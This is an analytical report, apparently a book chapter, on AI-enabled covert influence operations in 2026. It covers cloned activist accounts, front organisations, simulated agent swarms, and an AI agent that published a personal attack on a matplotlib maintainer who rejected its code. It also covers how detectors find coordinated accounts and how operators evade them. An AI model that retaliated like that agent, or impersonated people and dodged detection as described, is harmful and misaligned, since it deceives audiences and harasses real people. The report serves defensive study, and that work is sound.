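GoLaxy's documents describe invented personas. In four operations that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed in September and October 2026, the operators also used the names of real people and institutions, or hid behind organisations and bylines they had invented. JTRIG had used or proposed most of these methods.

### The cloned activist

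The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) is an Iranian opposition group, and the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) is its political front. Anthropic linked them to an operation aimed at Iranians inside the country and abroad. The operators shared Viktor, a Claude-based platform for AI agents.

One operator had the agent clone a real activist's personal Telegram account. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy his writing style, and the operator told it in Persian that it was now that person. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved.

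Impersonating an activist whom the contacts already knew saved the operators the slow work of building trust. The operators also avoided the trouble JTRIG's staff had in taking over a colleague's alias, because a language model can read thousands of posts quickly and imitate habits such as grammar without anyone listing them. But Anthropic's account includes none of the messages, so it is hard to judge how good the imitation was.

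Anthropic also doesn't say whether the activist knew the operation was using his name. If he had agreed to it, his contacts were still wrong about who was writing to them, but a phone call to him, which would normally expose an impersonator, might have reassured them.

The network also used the conversations for intelligence, analysing about 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It is unclear how many of these messages the agent wrote. The impersonation accounts also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. That probably looked less suspicious than it sounds, since people often forward news to everyone they know.

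The network also scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Anthropic thought the aim was probably to tailor messages to each group. The list would have endangered the people on it if the Iranian authorities had obtained a copy.

The operators also created AI-generated avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians, gave them Persian voices and had them promote the ten-point plan of the NCRI's president, Maryam Rajavi. They ran networks of Instagram accounts whose first posts avoided naming the Mojahedin, so that the accounts would seem unaffiliated. But most of the operation's output replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", which a reader who followed Iranian politics might have recognised.

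### Memory files and a committee

The operators filled the long-term memory files in each workspace on the Viktor platform with banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. These instructions let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. One operator added the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse.

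A dedicated committee still approved material, and content correctors sent their work to managers for review. This suits articles and videos, but a committee could hardly have approved every line of a live conversation. Anthropic doesn't explain how the operators supervised the AI clone of the activist.

The operation had more of the properties of an AI swarm than did the fake accounts for hire that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Its agent had a persistent memory, could work for a while unsupervised and adapted its replies to the people it talked to. But humans seem to have divided up the tasks, and there is no evidence that the agent changed the campaign's tactics on its own.

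The evidence for the MEK's involvement comes mainly from who the operators were and how they worked. At least four of them worked for official NCRI media outlets. The operators used the same methods in every workspace and often mentioned the MEK's leadership, but they shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic considered central tasking likely but could not verify how much control the leadership had. The operators repeatedly wrote "per our contract", which could mean some were paid suppliers rather than members acting on orders.

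Another case in Anthropic's report was closer to JTRIG's practice of befriending a target on behalf of SIS. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude for several days to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. The operator offered payment for information. Claude wrote the messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies in real time, whereas JTRIG's operators had been unable to use instant messaging in languages they did not speak. Anthropic suspected that the results were going to a case officer, and it believed with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

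### Dark Clark's research centre

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one operation from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI called the Russian one Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", a persona the operators used to control an organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center.

The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators, writing as Clark, hired real people as researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research. The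 evidence suggests that the employees did not know they were working for Russians.

The centre was a front, but its employees made it convincing because they could answer the phone, discuss their research and honestly deny any connection with Moscow. To uncover the deception, a reporter would have had to ask who paid them, and they would have named a woman who did not exist.

An earlier Russian front, the International Burke Institute, was much flimsier. In August, OpenAI banned accounts promoting the institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel that published copied research and credited articles to scholars who had not written them. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author who had not known that the website was using her name, and found others who had died before the institute existed. Burke therefore combined a false front with impersonation. Any of the living scholars could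 have disowned it, whereas the Social Research Center's researchers had really done their work and had no reason to disown it.

It is less clear what the centre achieved. Most of the operation seems to have aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of it to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Research on the Indian diaspora has no obvious connection with either aim, but the operators may have been building credibility to use later.

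Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the campaign's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content, but the exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

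Using ChatGPT for the internal reports was a mistake, because OpenAI was looking for influence operations. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, noted that the internal reports gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. An internal report can be more useful to investigators than a fake document, which shows only one piece of a campaign, because it may list all the other pieces.

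### The email to schools in Lima

The operators' most successful deception was an email to schools in Peru. They reported sending it in May 2026 from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education directorate. In it, they told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement many Poles blame for wartime massacres. They reported that some schools complied and sent back photographs.

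The email was impersonation, while the school events came closer to a false flag. Lautman writes that the operators claimed to have placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press, accusing Ukraine of spreading extremist ideology in Latin America. Anyone who believed the stories would have blamed Ukraine for events that Russian operators had arranged.

OpenAI confirmed that matching articles had appeared, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. It put Dark Clark in Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The politician's reaction fits that category. If the schools held the events, a rater could count them as concrete action and argue for Category Six, but the claim that they did comes from operators who had reason to impress their superior.

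The operators claimed responsibility for a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Both had previously been linked to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner Group. This link is one of the best clues to the operators' identity, but it is less reliable because OpenAI warned that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They may have belonged to Politology or may have been claiming its work as their own.

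They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, which fits either explanation. Which one is right matters because leaked documents, published by the journalism group Forbidden Stories in February 2026, indicate that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. If Dark Clark was linked to Politology, it may have been an intelligence operation, as JTRIG's were, but OpenAI could not establish that it was.

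### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation Bogus Bylines used the bylines of seven invented journalists, supposedly from Western countries, as false fronts. This was not impersonation, because the journalists did not exist.

The operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then to draft emails offering them to editors. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that almost 100 articles ran in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. They appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, more often after the US-Iran war began. The total includes syndicated articles, so the operators may have written fewer.

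Some articles were easier to place than others. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication, according to a disclaimer on the page. NPR also named Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, which did not respond to its request for comment. One of the outlets that carried the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but it is not known from that figure how many people read the articles.

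Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He may be right, but it is hard to judge how much ChatGPT helped without seeing the drafts it improved.

One persona, "Ervin B. Hoskins", was supposedly an American freelance writer. X publicly listed his account as connecting from West Asia through an Android app, and Instagram publicly listed his as based in Iran. The operators had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT, but evidently failed to hide the location of Hoskins's accounts. An editor who noticed this would have had reason to ask questions, but not proof that Hoskins was fake, since an American freelancer can live in the Middle East.

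The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI thought the whole operation looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for a client, but it could not identify the firm or the client.

### Borrowed organisations and testimony for the UN

In the last of the four operations, the operator copied real organisations instead of inventing them. Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A single user ran it through a Claude-based character called "Deadshot", hosted on a private platform. Deadshot was a set of instructions for the model and never appeared to the public, so it was not a persona in the sense used here. Across hundreds of sessions, its master file repeated the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood,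 an Islamist movement, worldwide.

The operator created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation, and used that name to publish human rights reports that came from a state. A reader who looked up the name would have found the real organisation and its history. The real organisation could deny responsibility only if it found out about the copy.

The operator also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. Claude wrote the full testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. Anthropic describes the UAE's side as a party to the war in Sudan, so diplomats would have heard one side's arguments presented as evidence from independent local witnesses. The method resembles JTRIG's blogs by supposed victims, except that this operation needed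 real people to speak. Anthropic doesn't say whether the two knew who wrote the speeches, and it could not confirm that anyone delivered them.

The testimony was meant to win credibility for an argument rather than to shift blame, so false front describes it better than false flag.

The operator also used Claude to help profile prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament, and to help compile dossiers on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. A network of about 300 fake influencer accounts amplified the campaign. An internal report called the network's "independence" its greatest strategic asset, but on 4 June 2026 its accounts posted near-identical graphics under one hashtag. The disguise was also weak on the operator's side, because the master file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work.

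### Why real outlets mattered more than AI

| Operation | Main known use of AI | Route to an audience | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned activist | Conversations, profiles and posts | The activist's contacts, NCRI media and amplifier accounts | Two |
| UAE-directed operation | Reports, testimony and profiles | Copied organisations and about 300 accounts | Three |
| Bogus Bylines: comments | Writing comments | Social media | Two |
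| Bogus Bylines: articles | Editing articles and drafting pitches | About a dozen online outlets | Four |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports | Peruvian and Polish press | Five |

The two highest ratings went to campaigns in which AI had a supporting role and genuine news outlets carried the material. Bot Mutiny likewise reports that, of the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed over two and a half years, those that place content in real media tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts. Nimmo, who had joined OpenAI after devising the Breakout Scale, gave the likely reason in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024). He said AI can produce more content and improve translations, but it does not solve the harder problem of putting that content in front of people in a credible way.

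Bogus Bylines offers the best comparison because the same operators used the same model for both articles and comments. The articles got into established outlets, while the comments went almost unnoticed. Part of the gap in ratings comes from the scale itself, because placing a story in a small outlet can raise the rating without reaching more people than a popular post would.

Publishing through real outlets does not guarantee a large audience either. Anthropic also found people, including a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, using Claude to edit and translate material for Russian state media. Some of the output went on air, but one Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's text had only about 2,000 views.

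The cloned activist's Category Two rating says little about what his conversations achieved, because they took place in private chats.

Real employees also explain Dark Clark's reach less well than real outlets do. The stories in the Peruvian and Polish press came from the school events, and nothing published connects those events with the Social Research Center's researchers. The researchers made the centre believable, but there are no audience figures for their articles.

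The Dark Clark operators may have used AI more than OpenAI could see, because the company can see what they asked ChatGPT but not what they asked other models. Politology, the network that may have been behind the operation, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, according to an investigation that Lautman describes. The investigation did not connect those subscriptions to Dark Clark, but operators with access to both models could easily have used one for reports and the other for propaganda.

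AI in a supporting role can matter a great deal if it removes the obstacle that would have stopped a campaign. The Iranian operators wrote their prompts mostly in Persian but needed articles that English-speaking editors would accept. JTRIG had been short of linguists for this kind of work.

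## AI agents that coordinate or attack without being told to

In every campaign described so far, people chose the goal and usually the targets. AI agents could take over more of the planning, but most of the evidence on how they would do this comes from simulations. In the clearest case outside a simulation, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software developer in February 2026, apparently without instructions from the person who ran it.

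### The argument about swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues argued that AI agents could overcome the limits of human troll farms. Their main example is Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose employees ran fake Twitter accounts around the American election of 2016. One per cent of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the cost and slow pace of human work held such operations back, though they don't attribute the limited impact entirely to technical shortcomings.

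A swarm would have fewer of these limits. Its agents could map a social network, find receptive communities and write to each one in its own slang. They could try many versions of a message, spread the ones that got the most responses, and keep this up for years.

The first harm Schroeder and colleagues describe is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If twelve neighbours have separately concluded that a new bridge is a bad idea, their agreement is some evidence that it is. Twelve accounts run by one system amount to a single opinion, but to a reader they look like twelve separate people. A swarm could therefore persuade readers without a good argument. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass politicians and journalists, and to fill the web with text that developers later use to train AI models.

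They present these harms as conditional, and one condition may be hard to meet. A system can only learn which messages work if people respond to them. The covert American accounts that Twitter removed in 2022 averaged about half a like per tweet, and at that rate a system would need a long time to learn which of two wordings was better. Agents that talked to people in small groups would get more feedback from each message, so the argument is stronger for swarms that infiltrate communities than for those that broadcast.

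It is also unclear how much a shortage of labour explains the Russian failure. The two 2026 campaigns with the highest Breakout ratings reached them through established news outlets, which more fake accounts would not have provided.

### Four levels of autonomy

Schroeder and colleagues sorted AI-enabled campaigns into four levels in their October 2026 paper on Africa. The right-hand column below applies their definitions to known campaigns.

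| Level | What the AI does | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content production | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators | Bogus Bylines |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Gives many accounts distinct identities, mostly under human direction | The fake accounts for hire that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Changes messages or targets in response to engagement, and coordinates accounts with less supervision | No clear case, though the cloned activist comes close |
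| Goal-revising swarm | Changes intermediate goals, reassigns tasks and sustains the campaign through feedback | None |

Even at the top level, which Schroeder and colleagues call speculative, the agents revise only intermediate goals. A swarm ordered to turn a town against a bridge might switch from arguing about cost to arguing about safety, but a person would still have chosen the bridge as the target.

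Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before fully autonomous swarms. People can supply established accounts, local knowledge and a reputation that readers already trust. They matter most in languages that models write poorly, including many African languages. Unsupervised campaigns are harder to run in those languages, but automated moderation is also weaker.

The four levels combine two qualities, how well agents coordinate and how independently they act, although the paper warns against confusing them. A single agent that works almost unsupervised does not clearly fit any of the levels.

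### Ten simulated operators and a hashtag

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues tested how AI agents would coordinate when they shared a goal. They put 50 agents on a simulated platform modelled on X. Ten were operators with orders to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 American election. Half of the 40 agreed with the campaign's politics and half opposed them. All 50 agents used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model.

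The researchers compared three conditions and ran each one three times, for 50 rounds:

- **Common goal:** The operators knew what they had to achieve but not who else was working on it.
- **Known teammates:** They also had the names of the other operators.
- **Group strategy:** They had the names and met in a private channel every five rounds. Each operator reviewed how the posts had done and proposed three ideas, which a separate agent combined into a ranked list of five.

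| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Group strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reposts that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Possible links between operators that formed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
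| Ordinary users' reposts per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues concluded that telling agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as letting them plan together, and on several measures the two conditions were almost equal. The paper's main text states that no condition included guidelines on coordinating, but an appendix contradicts this, describing the prompt for known teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the rise from 82% to 96% may only show that the agents followed instructions.

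The common-goal condition avoids this problem. The operators made up a fifth of the accounts and did not know about one another, yet 82% of their reposts were of other operators' posts. Agents with identical instructions can look coordinated without communicating, and a simple explanation here is that each operator had been told to spread the same hashtag. The easiest way to do that was to repost something that already contained it.

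The same explanation probably accounts for most of the similarity between their posts. Ordinary users with the same model scored only 0.61 to 0.63 on that measure, so the model alone did not make the operators sound alike. Learning who their teammates were raised the operators' score by just 0.01.

The agents that met to plan came up with familiar tactics, such as boosting posts that were already doing well, promoting one another and agreeing on key phrases. JTRIG's operators had used aliases to support other aliases in much the same way. The agents may have learned these tactics from the text used to train Llama, which presumably included plenty of marketing advice.

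Coordination helped the campaign only modestly. Ordinary users reposted the operators more, but they commented no more often, and the audience did not become more diverse. The hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts in the common-goal condition and 54% with a group strategy, but the common-goal figure varied so much across its three runs that the difference could be chance. Users can also post a hashtag without supporting the candidate.

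Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that ten operators can form a limited number of links, which may hide differences between the two more organised conditions. They also used only one model and one hashtag.

### A simulated campaign in ten phases

IO Factory, the simulator that Olejnik, Schroeder and colleagues presented in August 2026, runs a whole campaign on a much larger simulated platform. "Civilians" form the audience, and operators post through public accounts. A manager agent sends the operators private guidance but never posts.

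The campaign has ten phases. The operators first study the audience (reconnaissance), devise storylines (narrative design) and set up accounts (infrastructure). They then publish their first posts (content production), relay material through other accounts (laundering) and join civilians' conversations (integration). Next, they spread the message widely (amplification) and step back while it circulates (absorption). Finally, the manager reviews progress and may revise its guidance (adaptation), and the simulator measures the outcome (evaluation).

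People had already settled much of this plan by choosing the belief to change, the order of the phases and the actions allowed in each phase. The language model supplied the storylines, the posts and the manager's guidance. IO Factory therefore shows more about how a given plan unfolds than about whether agents would invent one.

To measure the campaign's effect, the researchers compared each run with a matched run that had the same civilians and rules but no operators or manager. The result is called directional lift:

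*Lift = change in belief with operators − change in belief without them*

If average trust in an institution rises by 0.5 points on the ten-point scale with operators present and by 0.3 without them, a campaign to raise trust would have a lift of 0.2, the difference between the two. The sign flips when the campaign aims to lower a belief, so a campaign to lower trust would have a lift of −0.2 in this example.

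They ran two campaigns, each with 13 matched pairs of runs, 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators. One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and achieved a lift of 0.13 for each. The other tried to lower trust in public institutions and achieved 0.34. The campaigns differed in their content, direction and number of targets, so the larger figure doesn't show that trust is easier to destroy than to build.

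Olejnik and colleagues warn that directional lift does not estimate real persuasion. In the simulator, when a civilian encounters a post, a language model judge rates how relevant and persuasive it is. A fixed formula then multiplies the persuasiveness rating by several other numbers, including the civilian's trust in the source and the judge's confidence. If the post is relevant and points in the campaign's direction, the formula usually moves the civilian's belief that way. The statistical significance of all three lifts therefore shows only that the simulator produces this movement reliably.

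The operators also had an unrealistically large presence. They made up one in eleven accounts, and about half of the civilians had recorded interactions with them. The Malaysian platform also ran about 1,000 fake accounts, but they were a tiny fraction of X's users. IO Factory's largest run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, tested only whether the software could work at that size.

A simulation is more useful for questions about method. Unlike on a real platform, researchers know exactly which accounts belong to the campaign and can run the same population again without it. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want to test detection systems against simulated swarms, and suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how swarms behave. That seems too optimistic, because a simulated swarm's model and rules determine its behavior. A detector that catches agents running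 on one model might miss those running on another.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use a computer's tools and accounts.

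Shambaugh rejected the change. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human to take part in any new contribution, and that he had written up this task so beginners could learn from it. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* notes that the project's volunteers were already dealing with a large volume of AI-generated code.

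The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice. It linked to the post in the discussion of its code and told him to "judge the code, not the coder". It later published an apology but left the original post online.

Willison (2026) quoted Shambaugh's description of the episode as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". He meant that the agent had tried to get its code into widely used software by damaging the reputation of someone who could refuse it. The operation was only partly covert. The agent's website identified it as an AI, and its complaint was obvious, but nobody knew who was running it. JTRIG had also used blogs to discredit people, but it wrote as their supposed victims, whereas Shambaugh really had turned the agent down.

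The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify accepting the change from anyone. But Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. His estimate was informal and commenters are not a representative sample, but it is some evidence that the post persuaded readers who had not seen the original discussion.

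The news site Ars Technica, with no involvement from the agent, then published an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site admitted that an AI tool had made them up and withdrew the article.

### What the operator had decided

Shambaugh and a reader reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, where the matplotlib team works. Shambaugh reported that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. No one person could have typed for that long. But nobody can tell from the log whether a person intervened in the eighth hour, and Willison noted that prompting an agent to write such a post would have been trivial.

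The operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment, according to Shambaugh. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for at least six days after the attack.

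The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not back down when it was right, support free speech, and not be an asshole. Nothing in it mentioned retaliation. The file also contained an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared, so either the operator or the agent could have written them.

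Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are only his estimates, but they seem reasonable. The agent had researched and published long posts faster than a person could have. The posts contained some obvious factual errors, and their style was very different from the operator's. But the operator had an obvious reason to deny responsibility, and nobody could verify the account or the file.

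Even if the operator told the truth, the agent acted on its own only in a narrow sense. The operator had set it up to publish regularly on a blog and given it standing orders to answer critics by itself, and its personality file encouraged it to fight back. The agent chose the target, did the research and decided to make the dispute personal.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether the operator ordered the attack, because either way one person with agents can now harass many people with little effort. That is true for the victims, but the difference matters for prevention. The threat of punishment might deter an operator who orders attacks, but it would do less to prevent attacks the operator never expected. For those, a rule that agents need approval before publishing about a named person would help more.

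One incident shows that such an attack is possible, but not how common it is. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), an interview for an actuaries' magazine, Shambaugh said that most of the poor AI-generated code he received still came from people using chatbots or agents. He also thought he had been lucky, because this agent had identified itself and he knew enough about the technology to understand what was happening. If an agent posed as an annoyed human programmer, its target might never suspect an AI.

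The operator is still anonymous. They switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh told Weiss that tracing the operator would probably take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, and then another to the email provider.

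## Detecting a network from its accounts and its text

Tracing the operator behind the attack on Shambaugh would take records that only companies hold. Outside researchers usually have to start with what accounts post publicly, when they post it, and which links and other users' posts they share.

A single account may reveal very little, so investigators look for groups of accounts that are too similar. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that this approach assumes real users normally show some individuality.

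### Accounts that share the same links

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the standard method in a general form. It works for almost anything accounts can have in common, including images, hashtags and usernames. Shared links are the simplest case:

1. The investigator counts how often each account shared each link and leaves out accounts that shared too few to judge.
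2. Common links get less weight, because sharing the same front-page story says little about two people.
3. The investigator computes the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts. It runs from 0, for accounts with no links in common, to 1, for accounts that shared the same links in the same proportions.
4. The investigator keeps only the strongest ties, which join some of the accounts into clusters.
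5. Somebody reads the posts in each cluster.

Suppose four accounts are discussing the bridge that a foreign ministry wants a port town to reject. Marta, an invented ferry pilot, and Ruben are the ministry's personas, while Olga and Tom are real residents. The table shows which links each account shared. Each link's weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula.

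| Link | Marta | Ruben | Olga | Tom | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper story about the bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Institute for Harbour Heritage study | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Blog about ferry jobs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Fish soup recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Town council budget | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Football results | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

Each account is now a list of weights, and the similarity of two accounts a and b is:

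*similarity = (sum of a's weight × b's weight for each link) / (length of a × length of b)*

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Marta's is √(0.69² + 1.10² + 1.10²) = 1.70, and Ruben's, which includes the recipe, is 2.34. The squared weights of their three shared links add up to 2.89, so their similarity is 2.89 / (1.70 × 2.34) = 0.73. Olga and Tom share only the newspaper story and score 0.48 / (1.75 × 1.75) = 0.16. No other pair scores above 0.16.

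A cut-off of 0.5 leaves one tie, between Marta and Ruben. Without the weights, Olga and Tom would also have reached 0.5, because of one story that everybody had read.

The tie justifies a closer look at Marta and Ruben, but two real members of an anti-bridge group could easily share the same study and blog. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and shared identities also make people act alike. Coordinated accounts are not always automated. Pacheco and colleagues found likely bots and people working together in the same campaigns, and they recommend inspecting suspicious clusters by hand.

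Investigators often compare several kinds of behaviour because they can't know in advance which will expose a campaign. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) examined shared reposts, hashtags, links, images and wording. Only reposts and wording produced ties between accounts that were strong enough to keep. Orlando and colleagues used the same similarity measure to compare what their simulated operators reposted.

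### Similarity by chance

Very active accounts can look alike by chance. In hashtag data from a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts, each with a similarity score of about 0.74. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. A fixed cut-off would have treated both pairs as equally suspicious.

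To estimate these probabilities, they randomly reassigned the hashtags among the accounts 100,000 times, keeping the accounts as active and the hashtags about as popular as before. They then combined the results for reposts, hashtags and links, and tested the method on nine operations whose accounts a platform had already identified.

The best version had a mean AUC of about 0.75. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen covert account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The method was almost perfect for a Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than covert ones.

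Even these figures cover only about half of the covert accounts. The rest could not be scored because they had not shared at least ten different items that other accounts had also used. An operator who shares little from each persona would therefore escape the test.

### What survives when a model rewords every post

Investigators can compare accounts in other ways too, and a language model that rewrites every post affects only some of them:

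| Signal | What investigators compare | Effect of rewording every post |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Exact wording | Removes it |
| Similar wording | Words and short phrases | Weakens it |
| Similar meaning | Numerical summaries of what posts mean | Little effect if the accounts push their message often |
| Shared links | Web addresses | None, but the operator can drop the links |
| Timing | Gaps between posts by different accounts | None, but the operator can stagger the posts |
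| Creation dates | When the accounts opened | None, but the operator can use older accounts |
| Shared infrastructure | Domains, servers and IP addresses | None, but the operator can use separate ones |

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested the first five signals on campaigns written by an open-weight model. They took real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran and added made-up channels running a known campaign, without posting anything to Telegram. Most campaigns had ten channels, each with ten ordinary messages a day as cover and either one or four that pushed a fictional story.

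The older detectors each failed once the operator made an obvious change. Matching identical text detected copied campaigns perfectly, but did no better than chance once each channel had its own version. Matching post times had an AUC of at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of one another, but about 0.5 when they spread their posts over six hours. Matching shared links also worked perfectly, but only while the posts contained links.

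Similar meaning was much harder to hide. The detector used a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It found every campaign that posted its story four times a day, with an AUC of 1.00, whether or not half of the posts were translated.

It failed in practice against quieter campaigns. When each channel posted its story once a day in its own voice, the AUC was still 0.87, but the ten channels it ranked most suspicious usually included no campaign channel. Real news channels that relay reports from the same agencies looked more coordinated than the campaign did. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels, an analyst would also have had to flag about 17% of the ordinary ones, or roughly 30 channels.

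The detector wrongly flagged about 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The groups were small, so these percentages are uncertain. Still, a platform that used such a detector to remove channels automatically would wrongly remove a much larger share of channels from some political communities than from others.

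Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote the ordinary posts. Every detector failed there because the ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did. Real users who let models write their posts could cause the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree, because they would use different models and have their own things to say.

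*TeleTwin* did not test creation dates or infrastructure. These should be the most durable signals because they do not depend on the text. A reused domain or hosting account helped expose both GCHQ's lurl.me links and LKM's fake newsrooms. But operators can hide these signals with effort, as the Malaysian platform did by aging its accounts and rotating their IP addresses.

### Detectors against accounts that adapt

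Operators may also change how their accounts behave once they know what detectors look for. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) simulated this contest between operators and detectors with data from 20 state-backed Twitter campaigns. The simulated agents started by imitating real covert accounts. The agents chose the emotion of each post, whether to write or repost, and how long to wait, and a language model supplied the text. The detector read each account's history post by post and decided whether to flag the account, clear it or keep watching.

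A detector trained only on archived campaigns missed 43% of the adaptive agents and wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary accounts. Tian and Rizoiu then trained a second detector against agents that were progressively harder to catch. It missed 15% of the adaptive agents and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary accounts. This test favours the second detector because it was trained on agents of the same kind. When they trained new agents specifically to evade it, it missed 18% to 23% of them, still a large improvement on the first detector's 43%.

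The agents trained to attract attention were easier to catch. They learned to repost emotional material about once a minute, as the archived campaigns had done. Agents trained only to evade detection waited longer and reposted less. Hiding therefore reduced reach, but agents that had first learned to attract attention kept much of their advantage while they learned to hide.

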